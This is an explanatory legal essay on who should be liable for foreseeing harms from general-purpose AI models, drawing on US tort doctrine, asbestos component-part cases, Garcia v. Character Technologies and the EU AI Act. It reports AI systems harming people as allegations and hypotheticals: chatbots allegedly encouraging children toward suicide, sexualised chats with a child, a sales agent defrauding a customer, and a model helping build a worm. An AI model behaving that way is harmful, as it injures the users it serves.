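# Who should be responsible for foreseeing how general-purpose AI models are used

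## The supply chain of a general-purpose model and the meaning of foreseeability

A general-purpose AI model, often called a foundation model, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. The company that trains such a model seldom controls everything that happens to it afterwards. Other companies train it further, combine it with their own data and sell the result, often to customers the first company has never heard of. When someone at the end of this chain is harmed, each company can say that another was better placed to foresee it. Lawyers handle that dispute through the concept of foreseeability, whose meaning is much less settled than its constant use in court suggests.

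### Four roles and what each one knows

In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer, the organisation that trains the original model, sells access to a small software firm. The firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on medical textbooks and case notes. A clinic licenses the firm's version and puts it into a chat service where patients can ask about their treatment. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or service for others. The end user is a patient who takes an arthritis tablet once a week. She asks the service whether she can take it with food. The reply answers that question correctly but wrongly adds that she should take the tablet every day. After nine days of daily tablets, she is in hospital.

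The names for these parties vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, count anyone who adapts a model for a specific use as a deployer, so the software firm would be a deployer and the clinic a professional user. They also use a fifth name, "recipient", for a person who is affected by an AI's action but had no part in producing it. The EU AI Act calls a system's developer its "provider" and uses "deployer" for the professional user.

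Nobody in the chain sees all of it. The developer knows how the model did on tests and where it tends to go wrong, and may know that it confuses "weekly" and "daily" in long answers, but it does not know that the clinic exists. The firm knows what it added, but it cannot open the model. As *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out, a company building on someone else's model cannot probe it as it would its own, and explanations of the model's output become less reliable along the chain when they rest on a supplier's explanations. The clinic knows its patients, and knows that they will read an answer on its website as if a doctor had written it. The patient knew that her tablet was weekly until the reply told her otherwise.

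Knowledge could in principle flow down the chain, but Reed and colleagues explain that it often does not, because companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or do not realise they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when different companies' work is combined. In the weekly tablet case, the developer's model might handle doses tolerably, but fine-tuning on case notes full of daily prescriptions might bias it towards daily doses, and nothing would go wrong until a patient on a weekly drug asked a question.

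Developers, too, can know less about their models than people assume. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford study that gave foundation models their name, notes that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a written description alone, an ability its makers had neither trained it for nor anticipated. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that developers should be held responsible because they have the computing power, time and access to investigate a model's behaviour, while ordinary people judge it badly because fluent speech in humans usually goes with good sense. Rane adds that developers have little incentive to look hard or to publish what they find.

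What a developer can foresee also changes after release. Before release, it has only its own tests. Afterwards, if the model runs on the developer's servers, its logs may show thousands of questions about medication, and it can work out that somebody has built a medical service. If that service had used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the developer would have no logs to check. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that having safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them, much as the arrival of radio obliged tugboat operators to listen for weather warnings, regardless of industry custom. However, developers who expect a court to read their logs may decide to keep fewer of them.

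### What "reasonably foreseeable" means

A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the defendant's position would have seen that it could happen, even if the defendant did not. Choosing not to look for risks is therefore a poor defence. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, notes that under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US law, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to learn how likely an injury is.

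The harm also does not have to be probable. In the Supreme Court of California's *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), two families alleged that workers had carried asbestos home on their clothes and that relatives had died of cancer as a result. The employers argued that they owed nothing to people who had never visited their premises. The court disagreed, counting as foreseeable whatever is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a thoughtful person to take it into account. It required foresight only of the general character of the harm. An employer did not have to know that one worker used to roughhouse with his nephew in his work clothes, because it is common knowledge that dust travels. The court did not require a scientific consensus about the danger either, but it limited the duty to members of the worker's household.

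This leaves open how to describe the general character of the harm. In the hypothetical chain, the same event could be described as "a patient gets wrong advice from a chatbot", which everyone could have foreseen, or as "a patient who asked about food gets the wrong interval for this particular tablet, because a firm had trained the model on a particular set of case notes", which nobody could have. As the description becomes more specific, fewer parties could have foreseen the harm, and the developer is the first to be excluded. The firm and the clinic could clearly have foreseen wrong medical advice, but the developer could have done so only if it should have expected medical customers.

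Whether an injury counts as foreseeable can depend on how generally it is described. Abungu (2026), who argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts should relax the test for injuries by autonomous AI agents, expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. The problem is much older than AI. *Foreseeability Conventions*, a law review article on why the concept has outlived its critics, quotes the torts scholar Clarence Morris, who observed that a detailed official description makes an accident unforeseeable, that a general one makes it foreseeable, and that there was "no authoritative guide" to choosing between them. The standard illustration is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which railway staff helped a passenger with a package onto a moving train, fireworks in the package went off, and a woman standing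 many feet away was hurt. Judge Cardozo described the accident in roughly that detail and ruled for the railway. Judge Andrews, dissenting, described it more generally, as carelessness by railway staff that injured someone on the platform.

The article's answer is that courts rely on conventions. They describe harms broadly in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and narrowly in contract, where a party generally recovers an unusual loss only if the other side knew of the special circumstances when they made the deal. For the same hospital stay, the patient's claim would go forward on the broad description, while the clinic's contract claim against the software firm for business it lost afterwards might fail on the narrow one.

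AI errors make foreseeability even harder to apply because they can be so odd, like a dosing instruction in reply to a question about food. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* calls the mismatch with existing legal categories a "foreseeability gap". One way to close it is to treat such errors as foreseeable as a class, even if no single one is. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps to establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but objects that it does not divide the fault among several parties. The objection is especially strong in a supply chain, because a description of the error general enough to make it foreseeable to every party does not help in choosing among them.

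### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and that the breach was the proximate cause of her injury. Duty is whether the defendant had to take care towards people like her at all, and a judge decides it for a whole class, such as companies that train medical models and the patients who rely on them. Breach is whether the defendant did less than a careful person would have done, for example whether the clinic should have had a pharmacist check every reply that mentions a dose. Proximate cause is whether the injury came from the risk that made the conduct careless. Zipursky gives the textbook example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on somebody's foot. Giving a child a loaded gun is negligent because it might go off, but the gun's weight caused this injury, and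 an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. In the same way, the clinic's failure to check doses would not make it liable if the patient had tripped on the stairs while reading a correct reply.

Under the American judge Learned Hand's formula for breach, a precaution is required when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The Third Restatement counts only the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, which excludes hindsight. Suppose the pharmacist would cost the clinic £20,000 a year, and a careful clinic would put the chance of a serious overdose at one in a hundred each year and the resulting loss at £3 million. Then P × L is £30,000 a year, so the clinic should have hired the pharmacist. The developer cannot do this calculation for a clinic it has never heard of, but it could perhaps do it for all its medical customers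 together.

American law is divided on whether foreseeability belongs in the first element, duty. California's courts treat it as the most important factor when they consider making an exception to the general duty of care. The Third Restatement, as Steenson (2023) explains, takes it out of duty and makes it a factor in breach, and replaces "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". Moving foreseeability to breach affects who decides. Judges rule on duty and can end a case there, as the trial judges did in both of the asbestos claims before California's highest court found that the duty existed. Breach normally goes to a jury, and for a developer that difference could matter more than any argument about its model.

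In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think the general duty of care already covers developers of the most capable models, because everyone owes that duty to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. But they concede that there is little if any case law on these developers, and that nobody can yet say how courts will decide which injuries were unforeseeable.

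### Why generality makes prediction hard

Most products have an intended purpose, which is the use the supplier states in the instructions and marketing. That purpose limits what can go wrong. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), the maker of an AI built for one narrow job, such as medical diagnosis, can better foresee the harms and so has a clearer duty to guard against them.

A general-purpose model has no such list. Bommasani and colleagues call these models "unfinished intermediate objects", which a different organisation may adapt for purposes nobody foresaw. They note that it is easier to reason about how a specific system affects specific users. A new use may not require further training. The clinic could have skipped the software firm and typed a paragraph telling the developer's model to answer patients' questions.

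In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English private law applies to new technology, published one on harm from AI. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and it may be difficult to show that a particular use was foreseeable when the model has so many possible uses.

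Much depends on the word "particular". The developer could not have named this clinic, but if it has thousands of business customers, it almost certainly expected some of them to build something for patients. An insurer similarly cannot predict whose house will burn but can estimate how many will. *Foreseeability Conventions* credits the growth of insurance and large-scale industry with widening what twentieth-century courts considered foreseeable. It also seems perverse to make a developer responsible for less the more its model can do. Still, the Taskforce has a point, because a developer responsible for every kind of use it could vaguely imagine would be responsible for settings it cannot inspect. Reed and colleagues warn against making any one party responsible for matters outside its own knowledge and control.

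### Predicting, informing and preventing

Some of this difficulty comes from confusing three duties. Predicting a use means working out what people will do with the model. Informing means passing on what one knows to those who need it. Preventing means changing the product, or refusing to supply it, so that the harm does not happen. "They should have seen it coming" can be a complaint about a failure in any of these duties, but a model's generality mainly excuses a failure to predict.

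The developer in the invented case did not need to predict the clinic to warn every customer that its model confuses weekly and daily doses. Bommasani and colleagues want something similar, with models tested on a representative set of possible uses and the results published, like the data sheets that accompany metals and plastics. A steelmaker can supply such a sheet without knowing which bridge its steel will go into. Rane goes further and would require the makers of closed models, whose code outsiders cannot examine, to investigate how those models behave, document their efforts to correct harmful tendencies and show outsiders the full range of that behaviour.

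Prevention may be easiest for someone who predicted very little. The clinic could have sent every question that mentions a tablet to a nurse without knowing why the model makes mistakes. The federal asbestos rules of 1972, which the California court cited, treated informing and preventing as separate duties: employers had to tell launderers that work clothes were contaminated, and they also had to provide changing rooms and separate lockers. A developer's usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of its model, informs customers of those limits and is some evidence that the developer had thought of the forbidden use, but it does not stop a chatbot from answering.

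The party liable to the victim may also have failed in none of these duties. In an example from the Taskforce's statement, reported by the law firm Mills & Reeve, an NHS Trust (a public hospital body) cannot escape liability for a defective AI diagnostic tool by pointing to the developer's fault, although it may seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. By the same reasoning, a clinic could have to compensate its patient for an error it could not have foreseen, and then try to recover the money from the company that could have foreseen it. So two questions arise whenever a general-purpose model causes harm. The first is which parties could have foreseen the use, and under what description. The second is which of them a court, a regulator or the public held responsible, and whether it was for failing to predict, to tell or to prevent.

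## How tort law treats suppliers whose products others finish

For decades, American courts have heard suppliers argue that the danger came from what someone else did with their product. Most of the leading cases concern pumps, valves and raw asbestos, which are very different from a language model, but a US judge would probably start with them. In some of these cases, the judges accepted that the supplier could have foreseen the harm but decided that this was not enough to make it liable.

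### The component parts doctrine

The basic rule is that a company that supplies a component is not liable for injuries caused by the finished product, with two exceptions. It is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the injury. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury. The rule is in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the part of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law that covers defective goods. The Supreme Court of California summarized it in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), an asbestos case discussed below.

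Sellers of parts should be responsible for their own parts and warn buyers about the risks of using them, but they can't practically follow the development of every product that might contain one. If a sophisticated buyer uses a sound part for a special purpose it is unsuited to, the seller does not have to warn the buyer or the buyer's customers about that use.

Whether a supplier could foresee how its product would be used matters surprisingly little to its liability here. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a company had sold silicone compounds to a maker of breast implants, knowing where the silicone was going. A California appeal court still found that the company owed no warning to the people who received the implants, because silicone was not inherently dangerous, the company had sold it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer had changed it substantially, and the company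 had little to do with making the implant.

A general-purpose model resembles bulk silicone in that a single supplier's material ends up in thousands of unrelated products. The comparison weakens when a court asks whether the part is defective. According to the Restatement, a basic raw material such as sand or gravel can be contaminated but cannot be defectively designed. A model's behaviour, however, depends heavily on its developer's choices of data and training, so a plaintiff can at least argue that its design is defective. In California, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

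Neither test is easy to apply to a component with no specific purpose. The hypothetical patient ended up in hospital because a clinic's chat service told her to take a weekly tablet every day. If the developer's model confuses "weekly" and "daily" everywhere, in gym schedules and payroll questions as much as in prescriptions, the confusion looks like a defect in the part. If it appears only after the software firm has fine-tuned the model on case notes, it looks like a sound part put to an unsuitable use, and section 5 protects the developer. The hard case is a model that confuses the two words rarely enough to be fine for drafting emails but too often for dosing. Test results from before anyone fine-tuned the model would settle the matter, but the developer holds most of them.

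Because most parts are meant to work inside something else, courts look for more than ordinary cooperation before finding that a supplier substantially participated in integrating its part into another product. In *DeLeon v. Commercial Manufacturing* (1983), a company built a custom bin for a particular factory, and a worker cleaning it caught her arm in a rotating shaft overhead. The bin's designer had visited the site but never noticed the shaft. The court thought a jury should decide how much responsibility the company bore. In 2006, a federal court in Florida held that a seat maker had not substantially participated in integrating its seats into Saturn cars merely because it had designed them with the carmaker. A developer that sells access to a standard model with standard documentation has done less than the seat maker. One that sends engineers to a hospital to help adapt the model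 for its wards is closer to the bin company, whose designer had visited the factory.

### When the danger comes from somebody else's part

Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier USS *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967, where he supervised the men who repaired equipment in the engine and boiler rooms. At least twenty years earlier, Crane Co. had supplied valves for the ship's steam system and Warren Pumps had supplied pumps. The Navy had specified asbestos for the insulation around this equipment and the seals inside it, and repairs released a lot of asbestos dust. But by O'Neil's time, crews had replaced the original seals, and other companies had made the replacements and the insulation. In 2004 he developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and he died just over a year later at 62. His family argued that Crane and Warren could have foreseen all of this and should have warned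 him.

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. This rule applies to both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. On negligence, the court assumed for the sake of argument that Crane and Warren could have foreseen the disease, but still found that they owed O'Neil no duty of care.

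The court reasoned that Crane and Warren had no control over what the Navy bought and earned nothing from the asbestos that injured O'Neil. If they had to warn about it, the court thought, every manufacturer would have to study every product that customers might use with its own, and consumers would get so many warnings that they would stop reading them. The court thought the family's theory could even require match manufacturers to warn people about lighting dynamite. Four years later, in the case about asbestos on workers' clothes, the same court gave foreseeability much more weight, but in that case the dust came from the defendants' own workplaces.

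The US Supreme Court took a middle course in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after serving on ships fitted with pumps, blowers and turbines. The manufacturers had often delivered this equipment "bare-metal", without asbestos, and the Navy had added the asbestos later. Unlike Crane's valves, which could have worked with other materials, this equipment needed asbestos to function as intended, a situation the California court had expressly left open.

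A federal appeal court had ruled that the manufacturers could be liable if they could foresee that the Navy would add asbestos. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, thought that this went too far, because a manufacturer would have to imagine every combination in which people might use its product and would face massive liability for guessing wrong. He also rejected the manufacturers' argument that they were not liable for parts they had not made or sold. The Court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when its product requires another part, it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product "requires" a part if, for example, the manufacturer tells customers to add it or the product would be useless without it.

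Under this test, what the manufacturer should have known matters only if the plaintiff first shows that the product needed the dangerous part. The ruling sent the case back for the trial court to apply the new test, without finding anyone liable. It covers only maritime law, which has traditionally been protective of sailors.

Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, would have kept the older rule that a company must warn only about its own product. The maker of a product is usually the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and Gorsuch argued that it has less reason to be careful if others share the liability. He also doubted that anyone could say when a part is "required" and not merely preferred, or where an integrated product ends. He asked why a whole ship would not count as one product if a turbine and its insulation do.

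That question is even harder for software. On the most natural reading of *DeVries*, the clinic in the hypothetical chain corresponds to the pump maker. Its chat service needs a language model, and if the clinic has reason to know that the model makes the service dangerous for patients who will not realise it, it has to warn them. The developer is more like the company that supplied the asbestos, which has to warn about the dangers of its own material but may not know where that material ends up. Kavanaugh thought that the maker of the finished product would often be better placed to warn for that reason, though he allowed that the parts maker might have a duty to warn in some circumstances.

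A developer could be in the pump maker's position if it sold an AI agent that was useless without access to the customer's email and files, because the agent would need a part that makes it risky. But a general-purpose model does not need medical case notes to function, so the software firm's addition would not count as required. The test also refers to a product's intended uses, which are hard to identify for a general-purpose model because either very few uses or nearly all of them could count as intended.

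### A part that is still running

The courts in these cases also assumed that the supplier no longer had the product. Crane had supplied its valves to the Navy two decades before O'Neil came aboard. A hosted model stays with the developer and runs on its servers. When the patient asks about her tablet, the developer's computers produce the answer, and the developer probably charges for it.

So the California court's reasons for protecting Crane mostly do not apply. The developer has a continuing relationship with the software firm and earns money from the use that caused the harm. It can refuse certain requests, close an account or change the model. An update might even introduce the fault, by changing how the model handles doses in a service that the clinic tested a month earlier. These facts remove the best argument against the developer owing the patient a duty, but they do not prove that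 it owes one, because it may not know that the service exists.

The pumps also released no dust, whereas the model writes the sentence that the patient reads. The nearest comparison in *O'Neil* is *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld* (2004), an earlier case about power tools. The toxic dust came from other companies' abrasive discs and the metal that the worker was grinding, but the tools threw it into the air, and the appeal court allowed the claim against the toolmakers. In this comparison, the developer's model corresponds to the tool and the software firm's training data to the disc. However, the Supreme Court of California explained that case partly by the fact that the tools could only be used in a potentially harmful way, while most of what a general-purpose model does is harmless.

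An open-weight model fits the older cases better. Once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot correct it or take it back, and may earn nothing from their products. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally reluctant to impose strict liability for dangerous objects that have already left the manufacturer's control. But the developer chose to give up that control, while Crane had no comparable choice about how to sell a valve.

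### Relying on the buyer to pass on the warning

William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver between 1969 and 1979, and learned in 2011 that he had mesothelioma. Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had manufactured the pipe. The pipe contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, because Johns-Manville recycled scraps of other products into it. Special Electric had brokered the crocidolite. The pipe carried no warning. A jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn and assigned it 18 percent of the fault, with 49 percent going to Johns-Manville and 33 percent to others. The trial judge overturned the verdict, reasoning that a company as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville needed no warning.

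The Supreme Court of California disagreed and let the verdict stand. But it accepted that a supplier can sometimes leave it to the buyer to warn everyone else, a defence called the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. The supplier must prove that it warned the buyer adequately, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned the end users directly.

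Special Electric failed on nearly all of this. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos in general was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody, and a former employee had testified that Johns-Manville did not even warn its own workers before the mid-1970s. The court added that a supplier cannot ignore signs that its buyer may not pass on a warning, and a buyer may have a commercial reason not to if the warning would make its product less attractive.

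This rule is probably the most useful of the asbestos rules for AI, because a developer can meet its duty without knowing who the end users are. It is also fairly demanding. Documentation that says only that the model can make mistakes is too general, like telling Johns-Manville that asbestos is dangerous. If the developer has noticed in testing that the model confuses weekly and daily doses, it needs to tell the software firm about that specific error, because the firm cannot discover it by inspecting the model. Johns-Manville had a research department and its own asbestos mine. A small software firm is a much less sophisticated buyer, so a developer will seldom be able to argue that its customer should already have known.

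Direct warnings also work differently for AI models. A supplier of raw material usually cannot reach the people who eventually handle it, and the court thought this could weigh in the supplier's favour. The developer of a hosted model could add a caution to any answer that mentions a dose, although the firm might remove it. With an open-weight model, the developer can do little more than publish what it knows. Either way, a warning would help a patient less than it would have helped Webb, who could have worn a respirator, because a patient who is told that an answer may be wrong still has to find out whether it is.

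Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the rule too lenient. She argued that warning a direct buyer is almost no burden, so a supplier should not be excused from it because the buyer ought to know of the danger already. She also doubted that suppliers are as cut off from end users as the majority assumed, since information technology may now let them learn where their materials go. She was writing about minerals in 2016, and her second point applies much more strongly to a company that logs every question its model answers.

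### Google as a maker of component parts

The first major attempt to use these doctrines against a supplier of AI technology was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla. 2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. According to Tech Justice Law, she alleged that his death was the predictable result of the defendants' conduct.

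Google had not released the app, so the claim against it depended on what it had supplied. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it publicly, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that its underlying model had been "invented and initially built at Google". Google began providing cloud computing to the company in 2023. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

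In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component part manufacturer to proceed. She reasoned that the claim would have failed if Garcia had meant only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made publicly available, because Google would not have supplied a part. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's specialised chips. The judge thought this could amount to substantial participation in integrating the model, unlike the seat maker's work in the Saturn case. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much meaning into its output.

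She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge, so showing that Google should have known is not enough. The complaint cited internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA, and the judge found that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She distinguished a Supreme Court case about Twitter because Twitter's services had been open to everyone, while Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

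Florida negligence law imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" that they are in a position to control. Conway found that the defendants met this description "by releasing Character A.I. to the public". This is the weakest part of the ruling against Google, because she treated the defendants as a group and did not ask separately how Google, which had not released the app, could have controlled the risk. Google would presumably have pressed that point later.

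The ruling did not find Google or anyone else liable. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The plaintiff's allegations and Google's denial never went to trial because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones.

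The ruling's reach is therefore uncertain. The relationship Garcia described, with shared founders, investment and tailored computing, is much closer than the one between a developer and an ordinary customer. A developer that sells the same access to everyone could cite the Twitter case. But an ordinary developer supplies the model itself, which is more than Google admits to doing, and a plaintiff could sue over a defect in the model without proving that the developer participated in the app.

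In the asbestos litigation, after Johns-Manville and other big suppliers went bankrupt, plaintiffs turned to what commentators quoted in *O'Neil* called "ever-more peripheral defendants", such as the makers of pumps and valves. In *DeVries*, the asbestos makers were bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune, which Gorsuch suspected had influenced the majority. AI start-ups also fail. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The model developers behind such start-ups are usually much richer, so courts will face similar pressure to find that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

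### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Instead of negligence, many legal scholars would apply strict liability or products liability to AI, or make developers answer for their models as employers answer for their staff. Others favour contracts between the companies or new liability statutes. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence should remain the main doctrine for developers of general-purpose models. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them today, since no state court has settled whether software is a product or a service.

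His central argument is that negligence covers more of the ways a developer can do harm than products liability does. Products liability generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover a model that the developer uses only internally, a model stolen because of poor security, or open weights released for free. Nor does it easily reach a developer that carelessly gives a dangerous model with no defect to the wrong customer. Negligence covers all of these because the test is whether the developer took reasonable care, regardless of how the model was released.

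The last example exposes a gap in the component parts doctrine. A model that competently helps a criminal is working as designed, so it is hard to call the model a defective part. A plaintiff suing in negligence can instead argue that releasing such a model to those people without better safeguards was careless.

Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence deals better with misuse, because a court can weigh the harm against benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. If the developer had to pay for every attack but collected nothing for the attacks its model helped to prevent, it might withhold a tool that does more good than harm.

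Van der Merwe and colleagues explain how a misuse claim works in a 2024 article. Courts now tend to treat misuse by a third party as breaking the chain of responsibility only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Since AI companies and independent experts warn publicly about serious misuse, a developer will struggle to call it unforeseeable. In one of the article's examples, a company releases a model without careful evaluation or effective safeguards, and within months somebody uses it to create a computer worm that they could not have made otherwise. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the company is plausibly liable. But they also point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, because those courts considered such liability undesirable, and that states may differ over AI in the same way.

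The articles pay less attention to modification by others. The 2026 article lists open releases and customised releases among the routes to harm that specialised doctrines struggle to cover, which implies that a developer's duty of care can extend to what it hands over for others to alter. The 2024 article observes that it will be harder to prove what caused an injury when fine-tuners and other companies are involved, and leaves the fine-tuners' own liability for later work. This omission is significant for a supply chain, because if the software firm's training created the dosing error, a general duty to take reasonable care does not settle whether the developer was careless to release a model so easily spoiled.

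The asbestos cases raise another difficulty. California's component parts defence applies to negligence as well as strict liability, and *O'Neil* rejected the negligence claim because Crane owed no duty, before any jury could consider what reasonable care required. Negligence is flexible only if the judge lets the claim reach a jury. The best answer is that the court protected Crane because Crane had no control and no continuing relationship, and those are weak reasons for protecting the developer of a hosted model. They are considerably stronger for an open release, which is one of the cases where Ramakrishnan most wants negligence to apply.

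Ramakrishnan himself considers an objection he calls the remedial black hole. Suppose a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. So the customer gets nothing from the developer or anyone else. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages in sexualised conversation with her also gets nothing.

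He replies that courts should extend the duty of care, so that developers must take reasonable care not to release models that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This seems reasonable, and it borrows standards that judges already know. But part of the objection still stands, because existing negligence law is inadequate, and the proposal depends on judges in fifty states being willing to change it.

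Ramakrishnan has a similar proposal for proving carelessness. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, as plaintiffs have alleged in suits against OpenAI, he expects that the family could usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, and he cites *Garcia* as an early sign of this. But finding that evidence is expensive, which may deter families from suing or force them to settle for little. He would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, as it sometimes can with ordinary products. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

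This works well when one company builds the model and runs the chatbot. When several companies are involved, a malfunction shows that somebody was probably careless but not who. Courts have traditionally drawn this kind of inference against whoever controlled the thing that went wrong, and in the clinic's case three companies each controlled part of it. A court could let the patient use the inference against all three and leave them to divide the liability among themselves. That would help her, but it would also make the developer explain an error it might never have been able to see.

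Ramakrishnan thinks that even with better doctrine, liability would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Google's researchers apparently gave Garcia some of her evidence by writing down their worries about LaMDA. The disincentive troubles him because society depends on developers to discover most of what can go wrong. He concludes that the US urgently needs regulation that applies before a model causes harm, with government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are looking for risks.

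## The EU AI Act's division of duties between model developers and those who build on them

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns duties in advance, whereas American courts decide after an injury whether a supplier should have foreseen it. The Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for. That works for a tool that ranks job applicants but not for a general-purpose model, which has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one. Lawmakers therefore wrote lighter rules for the companies that train these models, and a separate article for cases where someone turns a general-purpose product into a high-risk one. Regulators enforce the Act with fines and orders, and anyone who wants compensation has to sue under other laws.

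### Duties that follow the intended purpose

The Act treats models and systems separately. GPT is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around it. A "provider" is anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name, even for free. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system professionally. In the hypothetical medical chain, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of a system, the clinic is a deployer, and the patient has no duties.

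Most of the burden falls on providers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose, such as filtering job applications, is on a list that covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

A provider largely sets its own duties by what it writes about its product, because the intended purpose is whatever the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation describe.

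Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system has to look for risks for as long as the system is in use. These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a firm that sells a tool for ranking applicants should expect some busy recruiters to read the top ten applications and reject the rest unread. The firm has to reduce that risk through design where it can, add safeguards where it can't, and tell customers about any remaining risk. All of these duties fall on the provider, but only for risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or the information it supplies.

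Interaction with other systems is harder to predict. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now work worse, although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor was obviously careless, and only the hospital could see both systems.

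These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A company that sells a general chat assistant does not have to assess under Article 9 whether customers will use it to rank applicants, even if that use is obvious. The 2026 amendments made an exception for sexual images of people who have not consented. A provider can break the law without intending its system to be used to make such images, if that use was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate.

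### What model developers have to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and mostly concerns information. The developer has to keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to regulators on request. It also has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

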